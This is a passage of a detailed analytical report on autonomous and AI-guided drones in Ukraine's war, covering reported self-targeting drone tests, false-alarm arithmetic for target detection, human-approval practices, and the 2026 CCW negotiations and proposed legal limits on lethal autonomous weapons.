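Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2026) is the most detailed written guidance on autonomous drones. Geneva Call is a Swiss humanitarian organisation, but two of the four authors are lawyers in the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, and the defence ministry's legal department advised them. The guidelines call for meaningful human control over the choice of target and the moment of attack. They recommend using autonomous drones only where commanders know how many civilians are present, can watch the area continuously and intervene if something changes. They also recommend that a drone that loses contact return to base, shut down or neutralise itself, and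 that each system go through an Article 36 review before combat.

All of this is advice, and the lawyers write that the armed forces lack clear regulations on unmanned systems. Their checklist forbids a launch until the crew has confirmed every point, including that the operator keeps the final decision, unless a superior commander authorises it. Read literally, that exception lets a commander waive human approval.

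The guidelines also define an autonomous system as one that can select and attack targets without further human action, but they require a person to control both steps. The two are consistent only if the definition describes what the drone can do and the rule describes how crews may use it. The Azov officer who explained his unit's use of the Hornet drew the same distinction. The drone can still select and attack targets on its own, so compliance with the rule depends on each crew's discipline.

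Ukraine's Ministry of Defence recognises the duty to review new weapons, since its 2024 report on humanitarian law includes a section on Article 36. No review of a Ukrainian drone that selects its own targets is public. The duty starts with the study and development of a weapon, so Ukraine could not wait until mass production to carry out the review.

Ukraine's military has required human approval more because the software makes mistakes than because of the law. Every branch that Bondar spoke to said it did not yet trust the technology, because it produced too many false positives. In one case the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody was killed, but the people involved concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. Bondar called human approval a safety measure more than an ethical one. If she is right, commanders will have less reason to insist on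 it as the software improves, or as they come to believe it has.

### One operator, several drones

Human approval of individual strikes can weaken gradually while the official position stays the same. Swarmer's software, for instance, lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first. If a person has already approved the target, this matters little, just as it matters little which gun in an artillery battery fires first. It would matter much more if the software also judged whether the first strike had worked and sent a second drone. A soldier badly wounded by the first drone may no longer be a lawful target, so a person has to look again before the next attack.

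Giving each operator more drones also leaves less time for each decision. Suppose each drone finds one possible target a minute. An operator with five drones would have 12 seconds to judge each target, and an operator with 20 would have three. Real targets would not arrive so evenly, and several might appear at once.

Such groups are still uncommon. Dignitas Ukraine's *Are we anywhere near Skynet-like drones swarming the frontlines?*, published after Operation Spiderweb, answered "Not yet". In April 2026 Gatopoulos and Arhirova found developers testing coordinated swarms to ease the burden on operators, and in July Euromaidan Press still described swarms as pilot projects.

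Soldiers already approve targets that software has found. One told Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, that the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a square when the pilot may not see it. The picture may become clear enough to judge as the drone gets closer, but a pilot who approves the target without a clear picture cannot check the software's judgement.

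Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI. That is a fair description of a pilot who can't see the target, but it goes too far for one who has a clear picture and a few seconds to see that a supposed truck is a bus.

Drones that search an area, such as Azov's Hornets and the defence ministry's middle-strike drones, go a step further. Azov says an operator still approves each strike, but the ministry mentions no such approval.

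### The tests in Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov was more enthusiastic about autonomy than the ministry he led. In May 2026, while still defence minister, he told the New York Times' Kyiv bureau chief that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them would be protected. According to Kramer, in *Enter the killer robots*, he also said that the risks were "not as high as you think".

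President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov that summer. At the end of July, Fedorov revealed that Ukraine had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, adds that the drone was not in mass production, but does not give the number of strikes or the type of target.

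The risk to civilians in Crimea, where about two million people live, depends heavily on the type of target. A drone searching for trucks on the road to Simferopol would endanger many more civilians than one searching for a radar on an isolated headland. By late August nobody had reported deaths from the tests, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because a drone without a link sends back no video of what it hit.

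In the same month as Fedorov's disclosure, Tsvok said that Ukraine was not building fully autonomous weapons. Tsvok may have meant that no such weapon had gone into production, or that his own centre was not working on one. Fedorov also has some reason to promote the drone, since he named it among the technologies he would like to work on if he moved to the private sector. But he ran the ministry for six months and would have known whether the tests took place.

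The tests do not fit the guidelines that the Unmanned Systems Forces' lawyers helped to write. Another drone could watch the area during the attack, but without a link to the attacking drone, nobody could use its footage to stop the strike.

### The reported killings near Bakhmut

*New Scientist* made an earlier test public on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The claim that the drones killed soldiers comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

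Kokhanovskyy said that the crew had programmed ten quadcopters to fly to the front line and then switch to a "Terminator" mode, in which the software looked for and attacked targets in a set area. The drones had no connection to an operator and sent no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Crews later flew ordinary drones over the area and found that a couple of Russian soldiers and one truck had been hit.

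He dated the test to about two years earlier, which would be mid-2024. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places it near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during the Ukrainian counteroffensive. That counteroffensive was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. Either the test is about three years old or the reference to the counteroffensive is a mistake.

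Ukraine has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), because officially it does not field such systems. Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence of the test, and nobody saw the strikes. The crews inferred them from what they found afterwards, in an area where artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers. Unless the crews had filmed the same spot just before the launch, they could not be certain what had killed the men they found.

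The test is technically plausible, though. Free software that could detect people and vehicles in live video was available by early 2023, and a drone that dives at whatever its detector flags is much easier to build than one that attacks only the enemy. Critics of AI targeting complain mostly that it misses targets and confuses one kind of object with another, but neither problem would prevent such an attack.

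The results were also modest. Ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck, which is about as good as an ordinary FPV crew and worse than a skilled one. Internetua, a Ukrainian news site, said it was unclear how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots. It also quoted a Ukrainian commander who said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

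The claim that "everything it sees will be killed" may be a salesman's exaggeration. If it is accurate, the software did not distinguish fighters from civilians, and the attack's legality depended on whether the planners had established that no civilians were in the area. Even if they had, the drones could have attacked a wounded man as readily as an armed one.

### Arguments for going further

Officials' first argument is survival. Tsvok told the Associated Press that AI was "not only a competitive advantage", and that Ukraine had to make decisions faster than the enemy. Hoskins, despite his doubts about human control, thinks a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it has. He is probably right, but that doesn't show that letting machines choose targets would help Ukraine survive. Fibre-optic drones and guidance modules have already restored much of the capability lost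 to jamming, and a pilot still chooses the target.

The second argument is about soldiers' lives. Fedorov wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible, and believes that sensors, automated gun turrets and drones could replace much of the infantry at the front, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. Half a dozen rank-and-file soldiers told Kramer that they supported Fedorov's efforts to put fewer people at the front.

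Remotely controlled robots can do most of the work of keeping soldiers out of danger. Zelensky said that ground robots had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, including supply runs and medical evacuations. A robot that carries ammunition to a trench spares a soldier the walk even if an operator steers it from a cellar. Letting machines choose targets reduces the need for operators, who are also scarce but much safer than infantry. The manpower argument for autonomous target selection is therefore mostly about how many drones a limited number of crews can fly.

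Supporters also say that Russia is doing the same, and the Zaporizhzhia deaths suggest that it is. Eric Schmidt has warned that an army that waits for human permission may lose to one that doesn't. But Russia's conduct does not release Ukraine from its duties towards civilians, so this argument can justify a new weapon only if Ukraine can use it lawfully.

Fedorov's comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. Nuclear weapons deter because a single one can destroy a city and few states can build them. A drone carrying a computer that costs a few hundred dollars cannot destroy a city, many states could build one, and Russia already has its own version. Autonomous drones might help Ukraine hold the front, but it is hard to see how having them would deter an attack in the way he suggests.

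### Emptied areas and false alarms

The most serious argument for machine target selection is that parts of the front have almost no civilians left. Both armies' drones dominate a strip that Kramer describes as wider than the 18-mile (29 km) range of standard artillery shells. Fedorov expects the strip to empty of people entirely as machines take over the fighting. If only military vehicles are left in an area, even mediocre software will rarely misidentify civilians as targets.

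The share of a detector's alerts that are false depends on the ratio of civilian to military vehicles. Suppose a detector finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones (these rates are invented for illustration). On a road with 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would on average flag 9 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its alerts would be wrong. With 10 military and only 10 civilian vehicles, it would still flag 9 military vehicles on average, but would produce only about one false alarm in every ten searches.

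| Case | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military, 1,000 civilian | 9 of 10 | 10 | 53% |
| 10 military, 10 civilian | 9 of 10 | 0.1 on average | 1% |
| 10 military, 10 civilian, software that attacks everything | 10 of 10 | 10 | 50% |

The first two rows have the same detector and differ only in traffic. A commander can therefore learn very little from a claim that software is "99% accurate" on civilian vehicles without knowing how many vehicles are in the area. On the busy road, a drone that dived at the first thing its software flagged would be slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one.

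The last row represents something like Kokhanovskyy's "Terminator" mode. If planners skip recognition because an area has been emptied, half the alerts are wrong again, even with only ten civilian vehicles there. Emptying an area makes a discriminating detector much safer to use but does not remove the need for one.

False alarms also matter more than missed targets here. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would mean one more military vehicle detected on the busy road, but all ten false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove nine of them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes a 70% detection rate but no false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the ministry can repeat this calculation with real numbers.

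The rare civilian in an emptied area is no safer than a driver on the busy road. Each has a 1% chance of being flagged every time the software makes an independent judgement, so the total risk grows if drones keep passing overhead. The errors are also unlikely to be random. If the software mistakes one model of van for a military truck, it may do so every time, putting a volunteer who drives that van into a front-line town every week to evacuate the elderly at risk on each trip.

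Human approval can prevent more mistaken attacks on the busy road than in the emptied area. On the road, an operator who checks 19 alerts carefully can prevent ten attacks on civilians. In the emptied area, about 90 of every 91 alerts are correct, so the operator has few mistakes to catch and may get used to accepting every alert, including the wrong one.

It is also hard to know whether an area is empty of civilians. Civilians were still driving in the front-line city of Kostiantynivka when Russian drones hit vehicles there in April 2025. An army can warn people to leave, but those who stay keep their legal protection. Geneva Call's guidelines sensibly ask commanders to know how many civilians are present. That takes reconnaissance shortly before the strike, because a map of evacuated districts can be weeks out of date.

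### Friendly fire, surrender and escalation

Removing civilians from an area does not protect friendly troops there. Small groups of soldiers from both armies move through the same ruined villages, and the software cannot reliably tell them apart. Attacking only equipment would reduce the danger, and Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the technology focused mostly on equipment for now. But both armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and each captures vehicles from the other. Commanders can keep their own troops out of a search area for half an hour, as they do before an artillery barrage, but the drone must then reliably stay inside it.

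Some Ukrainian officers have a more basic objection, that Fedorov's plans for a rapid move to unmanned fighting ignore the reality of the trenches. They were arguing mainly about infantry and armoured assaults, not about who chooses a drone's target. But their scepticism bears on the survival argument, because an army that still needs men to hold ground cannot count on autonomous drones to replace them soon.

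Kramer argues, only briefly, that wars take unpredictable turns and that removing people from decisions adds to the risk of escalation. The argument seems fairly weak for strikes at the front, since a mistaken attack on a truck would hardly change a war in which Russia launches thousands of long-range drones a month. It is stronger for long-range drones. If one searching a Crimean harbour for warships hit a foreign cargo ship, the strike could draw in another government, and Ukraine might be unable to explain why the drone had attacked. The war could also escalate if each army cited the other's autonomous strikes as grounds for dropping its own limits.

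Surrender is the hardest case for the emptied-area argument, because soldiers can surrender even where no civilians are present. At the end of January 2026, three wounded Russian soldiers came out of a building and surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot, according to The Public's *The war in Ukraine has become a testing ground for combat robots*. Euromaidan Press reports that operators fire Ukraine's armed ground robots by remote control, so presumably someone was watching the men and could hold fire. A drone in Kokhanovskyy's "Terminator" mode would have attacked them.

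Developers could try to train software to recognise surrender using Ukraine's library of battlefield video, which includes footage of people running, hiding or reacting in other ways as an attack drone approaches. But a frightened person who means to surrender may also run or hide at first, and one who is badly wounded may do nothing. A pilot can misread such scenes too, but can also circle and wait. Geneva Call asks crews to use their drones to pass on instructions for surrendering safely.

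Ukraine also has a military reason to keep surrender possible, because Russian soldiers who know they cannot surrender to a drone have one less reason to stop fighting.

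## The Geneva text of 2026 and the decision not to negotiate a treaty

Ukraine's requirement for human approval is national policy, which the government can change without telling anyone. A treaty obligation would be harder to drop. On 4 September 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed on what an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems might contain, but on 21 November they declined to start negotiating it as a treaty.

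The Convention itself has few rules about weapons. States add those through protocols, which are separate treaties that bind only the states that join them. There are five so far, on subjects such as mines and blinding lasers, and supporters of a treaty want a sixth on autonomous weapons.

### How 128 states wrote one text

The Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that has worked on lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2017, drafted the text. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. This allowed governments for and against a treaty to edit the same document.

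The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a single draft, the "rolling text", according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He was speaking a week after the adoption, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's Review Conference, and his remarks come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions of the draft from December 2025, June 2026, July and 3 September before the final report.

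Under the consensus rule, a text passes only if no party objects, so a single government can keep out a sentence that the other 127 want. The rest must then decide whether a weaker text is better than none. The United Nations transcript for 3 September, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records Switzerland's warning that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil called further dilution "untenable". Both countries joined the consensus the following night, despite more deletions.

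### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set its target parameters beforehand.

The adopted characterisation, in paragraph 25, also depends on capability. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch read into the record, a few hours before the adoption, the group's understanding that a system is covered if it "is capable of" these functions, whatever its intended purpose or primary function. The group did not adopt some delegations' proposals to define systems by purpose or primary function. Under such a definition, a manufacturer could have described a drone as piloted and kept its autonomous mode in reserve.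 The capability test covers more weapons, probably including drones such as the Hornet if, as the Azov officer said, they can attack without an operator.

It was harder to settle how much a person must decide beforehand for a weapon not to count as autonomous. Paragraph 25 refers to a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a type of target and the system picks the individual objects, the weapon still counts as autonomous. A commander who sends drones against a column of trucks they have already identified has chosen a specific group, but one who sends drones to attack any military trucks found along a road has chosen only a type of target.

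In August the chair had suggested adding the word "specific", and a delegation quoted in another United Nations transcript thought it might make the paragraph more precise. The word also brings the characterisation closer to the duty to verify targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that this duty applies to the particular person or object under attack. Classifying mobile rocket launchers as military objectives doesn't establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a civilian van.

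In den Bosch's explanation is on the record but is not part of the paragraph. Colombia and Ireland want future work to rely on it. Türkiye recorded its view that the characterisation is only descriptive, and the paragraph allows for later changes.

### Human judgement, risk and accountability

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026), published by a peace organisation that favours a treaty, reports that in March the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Delegations describe the adopted requirement as "control and human judgment", which the people using a weapon need in order to comply with the law of armed conflict. The new word order looks like a compromise, because "human" now describes the judgement but not necessarily the control. France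 nevertheless read the report as reaffirming that humans exercise control over these systems.

Italy noted that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye said it does not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On these readings, a commander could arguably meet the requirement by setting limits before launch, even if nobody could contact the weapon afterwards. Cuba had wanted meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life cycle and regretted that the report did not include it.

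The December draft listed ways of maintaining control. States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, make sure they can deactivate it or that it can neutralise itself, and confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Norway reported that the adopted version contains "a number of basic measures" of this kind, but not all those Norway considers important. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was more critical, saying that the report mostly restates general principles of humanitarian law and does not give the people who develop and use the weapons the operational guidance they need.

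The adopted risk measures apply at various stages from a weapon's development to its use. They include legal reviews and steps against bias, and are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The December draft had asked states to ensure that people did understand these. In den Bosch changed this in the last week because, he explained, understanding is difficult to ensure.

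The text keeps the central principle on accountability, that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. The December draft also required states to investigate and report incidents that might involve violations, but In den Bosch shortened what appears to be this passage to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. Mexico wanted stronger rules on accountability and on traceability, which would help investigators of strikes like the one in Zaporizhzhia reconstruct what a weapon did and why.

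The text is not binding. Türkiye stated that even the paragraphs containing "must" reflect only each state's existing obligations. It added that it had not joined Additional Protocol I and that the work should not become the basis for a treaty.

### What the last week removed

Austria told the preparatory meeting that the agreed text was well below its expectations. It complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. The table compares the December draft with what delegations said about the adopted report.

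| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | Removed by 3 September |
| Weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition, according to Brazil and the ICRC |
| Systems that change their own mission parameters | States should prevent significant changes without human intervention | Absent, according to Norway and France |
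| Legal review after significant modifications | States should carry it out | Absent, according to Ireland and France |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders should give them due regard | Absent, according to Ireland, Panama and Cuba |
| Reliability, predictability and traceability | Not mentioned by name | In the June draft but absent from the report, according to Ireland |

In den Bosch explained the first of these deletions on 3 September. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language. The alternative, "should", risked weakening existing obligations. He therefore removed the whole paragraph and suggested that it might return in future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the decision. Armenia welcomed the draft, although it would have liked the text to cover transfers of autonomous weapons.

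Brazil was not quite right to say that every earlier version had included reliability, predictability and traceability. The December draft uses none of those words, although it does require commanders to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. Armenia was still welcoming safeguards on reliability on 3 September, so the group probably removed that language in the last day and a half. The rule on mission parameters also seems to have survived until late, since Türkiye was still recording a reservation about a paragraph on the subject on the afternoon of the adoption.

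The missing rule on modifications would have mattered a great deal for the drones in Ukraine, whose recognition software changes often. The United States listed modifications among the topics the group had not had enough time to agree on. Norway and the ICRC thought states could settle such questions during treaty negotiations.

The public transcripts don't show who asked for each deletion, partly because in den Bosch moved the most disputed paragraphs to informal meetings. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) blames those two countries for watering down the report. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the accusation fits the objections the United States raised openly in March and Russia's stated opposition to any new restrictions.

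The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the agreement a positive signal at a time of geopolitical division. Even critics such as Austria and Norway wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations.

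### The positions before November

Russia argues that existing law is enough. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions or bans. Russia also believes autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

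Russia is right that existing law covers a good deal, since the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution forbid an attack on a civilian petrol station. Those duties are much less specific about how long a drone may search alone, or whether anyone has to be able to recall it. If each state answers those questions for itself, Russia can count a drone with no radio link as under human control because people chose its destination.

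The United States favoured voluntary norms and mostly wanted to leave controls to individual states, within humanitarian law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes the United States, Russia and Israel as resisting a timetable for binding rules. At the preparatory meeting, the United States asked for a mandate of several years, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. It argued that legal and technical questions needed more detailed work. Knowing how other armies test and review these weapons would help, but because the exchanges would be voluntary, a government with something to hide could decline to share.

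China made a short, noncommittal statement. It supported the continued development of rules within the Convention and wanted a mandate that everybody could accept. India stated its concerns more explicitly. It wanted rules that would not stigmatise the technology or impede legitimate research, and reminded the others that states live in "different security realities".

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol and wanted negotiations to finish within a year. Austria argued that without common rules, differing national interpretations could undermine the law. New Zealand thought that a binding instrument would strengthen compliance. Ireland considered another round of conceptual discussion inappropriate after ten years of it. An Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, almost as many as the expert group had used in the previous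 three years.

Singapore made the best case against rushing into a treaty. Its delegate called a treaty the "gold standard" but said a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Singapore thought more technical work could help settle the disagreements first. Supporters of a protocol could reply that Russia and the United States had taken part in years of such work and still opposed binding rules.

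The ICRC wanted negotiations to start at once. Its delegate said repeatedly that the old mandate was over and should not be renewed. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) had also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Support for binding rules grew during the year, though the counts measure different things. Varella reports that more than 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text when the March session began, and more than 70 when it ended. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, gave a similar total in August, including 66 CCW parties, just over half of the 128. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published in November, gives a larger figure, but according to Jurist, a legal news service, this includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. If all 98 were parties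 to the Convention, they would make up about 77% of its members, but the August count included states that had not joined.

### The Review Conference

Russia stalled the Geneva conference on its opening day, 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Observers include the ICRC and campaign groups, which were among the strongest supporters of a treaty. The consensus rule also applies to procedure, so a state can hold up a conference before anyone discusses its subject.

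Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the mandate changed over the following days.

| When | What the draft mandate would have done |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
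| Friday night | Produce a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The supporters of a treaty made most of their concessions on the Friday night, when they gave up the guarantee that the result would be binding. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any kind of negotiations.

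Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, attributes the failure to Russian objections. Jurist and Løvold blame both countries, though the last objections Løvold describes are Russia's. The United States had helped to weaken the proposal earlier in the week. The drafting took place behind closed doors, so it is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 version if Russia had.

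Under the final mandate, the Group of Governmental Experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This goes a little further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But Russia and the United States can each block a protocol at the end of the process, just as they could have at the beginning. Either could also have blocked one in a treaty negotiation under the consensus rule, so supporters of a protocol lost a clear aim and a deadline, but not a guaranteed treaty.

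Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it an achievement but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Diplomats are very slow." UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding agreement in 2026, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

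The CCW's record gives little reason to expect a quick treaty. Its parties adopted a protocol in 2003, but it mainly deals with clearing unexploded munitions after the fighting. The Guardian reports that the Convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, a claim that leaves out this protocol.

### Ukraine and the General Assembly

Twenty-six states spoke about autonomous weapons at the preparatory meeting in September. Ukraine was not one of them, although its army uses AI-guided drones on a larger scale than almost any other. None of the speakers mentioned the war in Ukraine, although The New York Times had published its investigation of the Zaporizhzhia deaths only about two weeks earlier. Ireland came closest, saying that armies were increasingly using such systems on the battlefield. Varella's report on the March session cites Iran and Gaza, but not Ukraine, as examples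 of the harm military AI does.

Diplomats may have had tactical reasons for this. They needed Russia's agreement, and accusing it of the first documented killings of civilians by such a drone would not have helped. The evidence was also new and came mostly from Ukrainian officials. Still, this was the most relevant case available for understanding what happens when a drone has no link to its operators.

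Bot Mutiny's summary of the November talks groups Ukraine with European and NATO states rather than with the seven states that led the push for a protocol. Binding rules would give Ukraine another legal argument against Russia's pilotless drones, but they could also restrict the self-targeting drone that Ukraine has tested in Crimea.

States can avoid the consensus rule by going to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2023, 2024 and 2025 it adopted resolutions on lethal autonomous weapon systems, each with the support of more than 150 states. Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two but opposed the third. Ukraine did not vote against any of them. The resolutions are not binding and mainly called for reports and further consultations.

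The Assembly can also launch treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a separate conference. Løvold concludes that states wanting rules on autonomous weapons will now have to pursue them outside the CCW.

Russia has said that discussing the subject outside the Convention would be counterproductive, and India opposes parallel sets of rules. Even South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks elsewhere. The Assembly could produce a stronger treaty than the CCW, but it could not make Russia or the United States join.

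That would matter a great deal to Ukraine. It joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the CCW after talks there produced only partial restrictions. Russia never joined, and laid mines across large parts of Ukraine after invading. In 2025 Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations under the treaty.

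## How proposed limits would apply to these cases

Wherever states negotiate, they will have to agree which weapons the rules cover and what the rules forbid. The drones in this war are a good test of the main proposals because several are close to the line between assisted and autonomous weapons.

The text the Geneva experts adopted in September defines lethal autonomous weapons but adds few new limits. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the central paragraph, which covers any combination of weapons and technology that can carry out an attack by itself, from finding the target to striking it, "in a way that results in loss of life".

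The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The version that the ICRC (2026) supports would prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target humans directly. Regulation would limit how armies use the remaining weapons. The December 2025 draft listed possible limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft wording for two stricter rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the general description, such as a shape or heat signature, that the weapon compares with its sensor readings. The second would let armies use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature,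 such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. Under this rule, a pilot could lawfully attack a civilian bus carrying soldiers but an autonomous weapon could not, because the bus is a military objective only while it is being used that way.

In the table, "allows" means that a proposal adds nothing to existing law. An attack with any of these drones can still be a war crime under that law.

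| Weapon | Geneva definition | Two-tier approach | Ban on targeting people | Only objects military by nature | Limits on area, duration and number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance module | Not covered | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Fibre-optic drone | Not covered | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Interceptor whose pilot confirms the target | Probably not covered | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
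| Gun turret that fires by itself | Probably covered | Restricts | Allows | Allows | Restricts |
| Bumblebee | Covered only if it can attack unaided | Allows; restricts or forbids if covered | Forbids if covered and able to target people | Restricts if covered | Restricts if covered |
| Group of drones attacking a target a person chose | Probably not covered | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Group of drones that finds its own targets | Covered | Forbids if unpredictable, otherwise restricts | Forbids if able to target people | Restricts | Restricts |
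| AI-guided Molniya | Covered, on the chair's reading | Restricts, or forbids if unpredictable | Allows if it looks only for objects | Forbids the petrol station strike | Restricts, but might allow the strike |
| Ukraine's tests in Crimea | Covered | Restricts, or forbids if aimed at people | Allows if aimed only at equipment | Depends on the targets | Restricts |
| Reported test near Bakhmut | Covered | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Restricts |

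### Assisted drones and unused autonomous modes

None of the proposals would cover terminal guidance or fibre-optic drones, because a person picks the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) states this explicitly for software that locks on to a target somebody has already defined. These drones and ordinary FPV drones account for most of the drone strikes in this war, so a treaty based on any of these proposals would leave Ukraine free to use nearly everything it now relies on.

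The Bumblebee is harder to classify because the Geneva definition depends on what a weapon can do. A source close to its maker says the company does not support autonomous target selection, which would put the drone outside the definition. The same company's Hornet probably meets the definition, even though Azov's crews approve every strike.

Combining the definition with the ICRC's rules would have an odd result. Suppose an Azov operator approves a Hornet attack on a civilian tanker that the Russian army has hired to carry diesel. The tanker is a military objective only because of its use, so the Hornet attack would be unlawful, but an FPV pilot looking at the same tanker could lawfully hit it. The ICRC's ban on targeting people goes further because it covers how a weapon is "designed or used". A Hornet that could attack infantry unaided would probably break the ban even if no crew ever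 enabled that mode.

Supporters could reply that a crew can switch on an unused mode at any moment without outsiders noticing. That is a good reason to be strict, but a rule that treats careful and careless crews alike also gives armies a reason to hide what their drones can do. It might be better to apply the ban on targeting people to a weapon's design, and the rule about military objects only when nobody approves the target.

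### Turrets that shoot at uncrewed drones

The definition of *lethal* weapons probably covers a turret that opens fire by itself over Kyiv, even if its targets, like Sky Sentinel's, have nobody on board. According to the United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the experts, recorded that "capable of" also applies to how a system engages its target, so the system only has to be able to kill. Lundgren and Wood point out that many weapons built solely to destroy objects can kill, for example when debris falls on an inhabited area.

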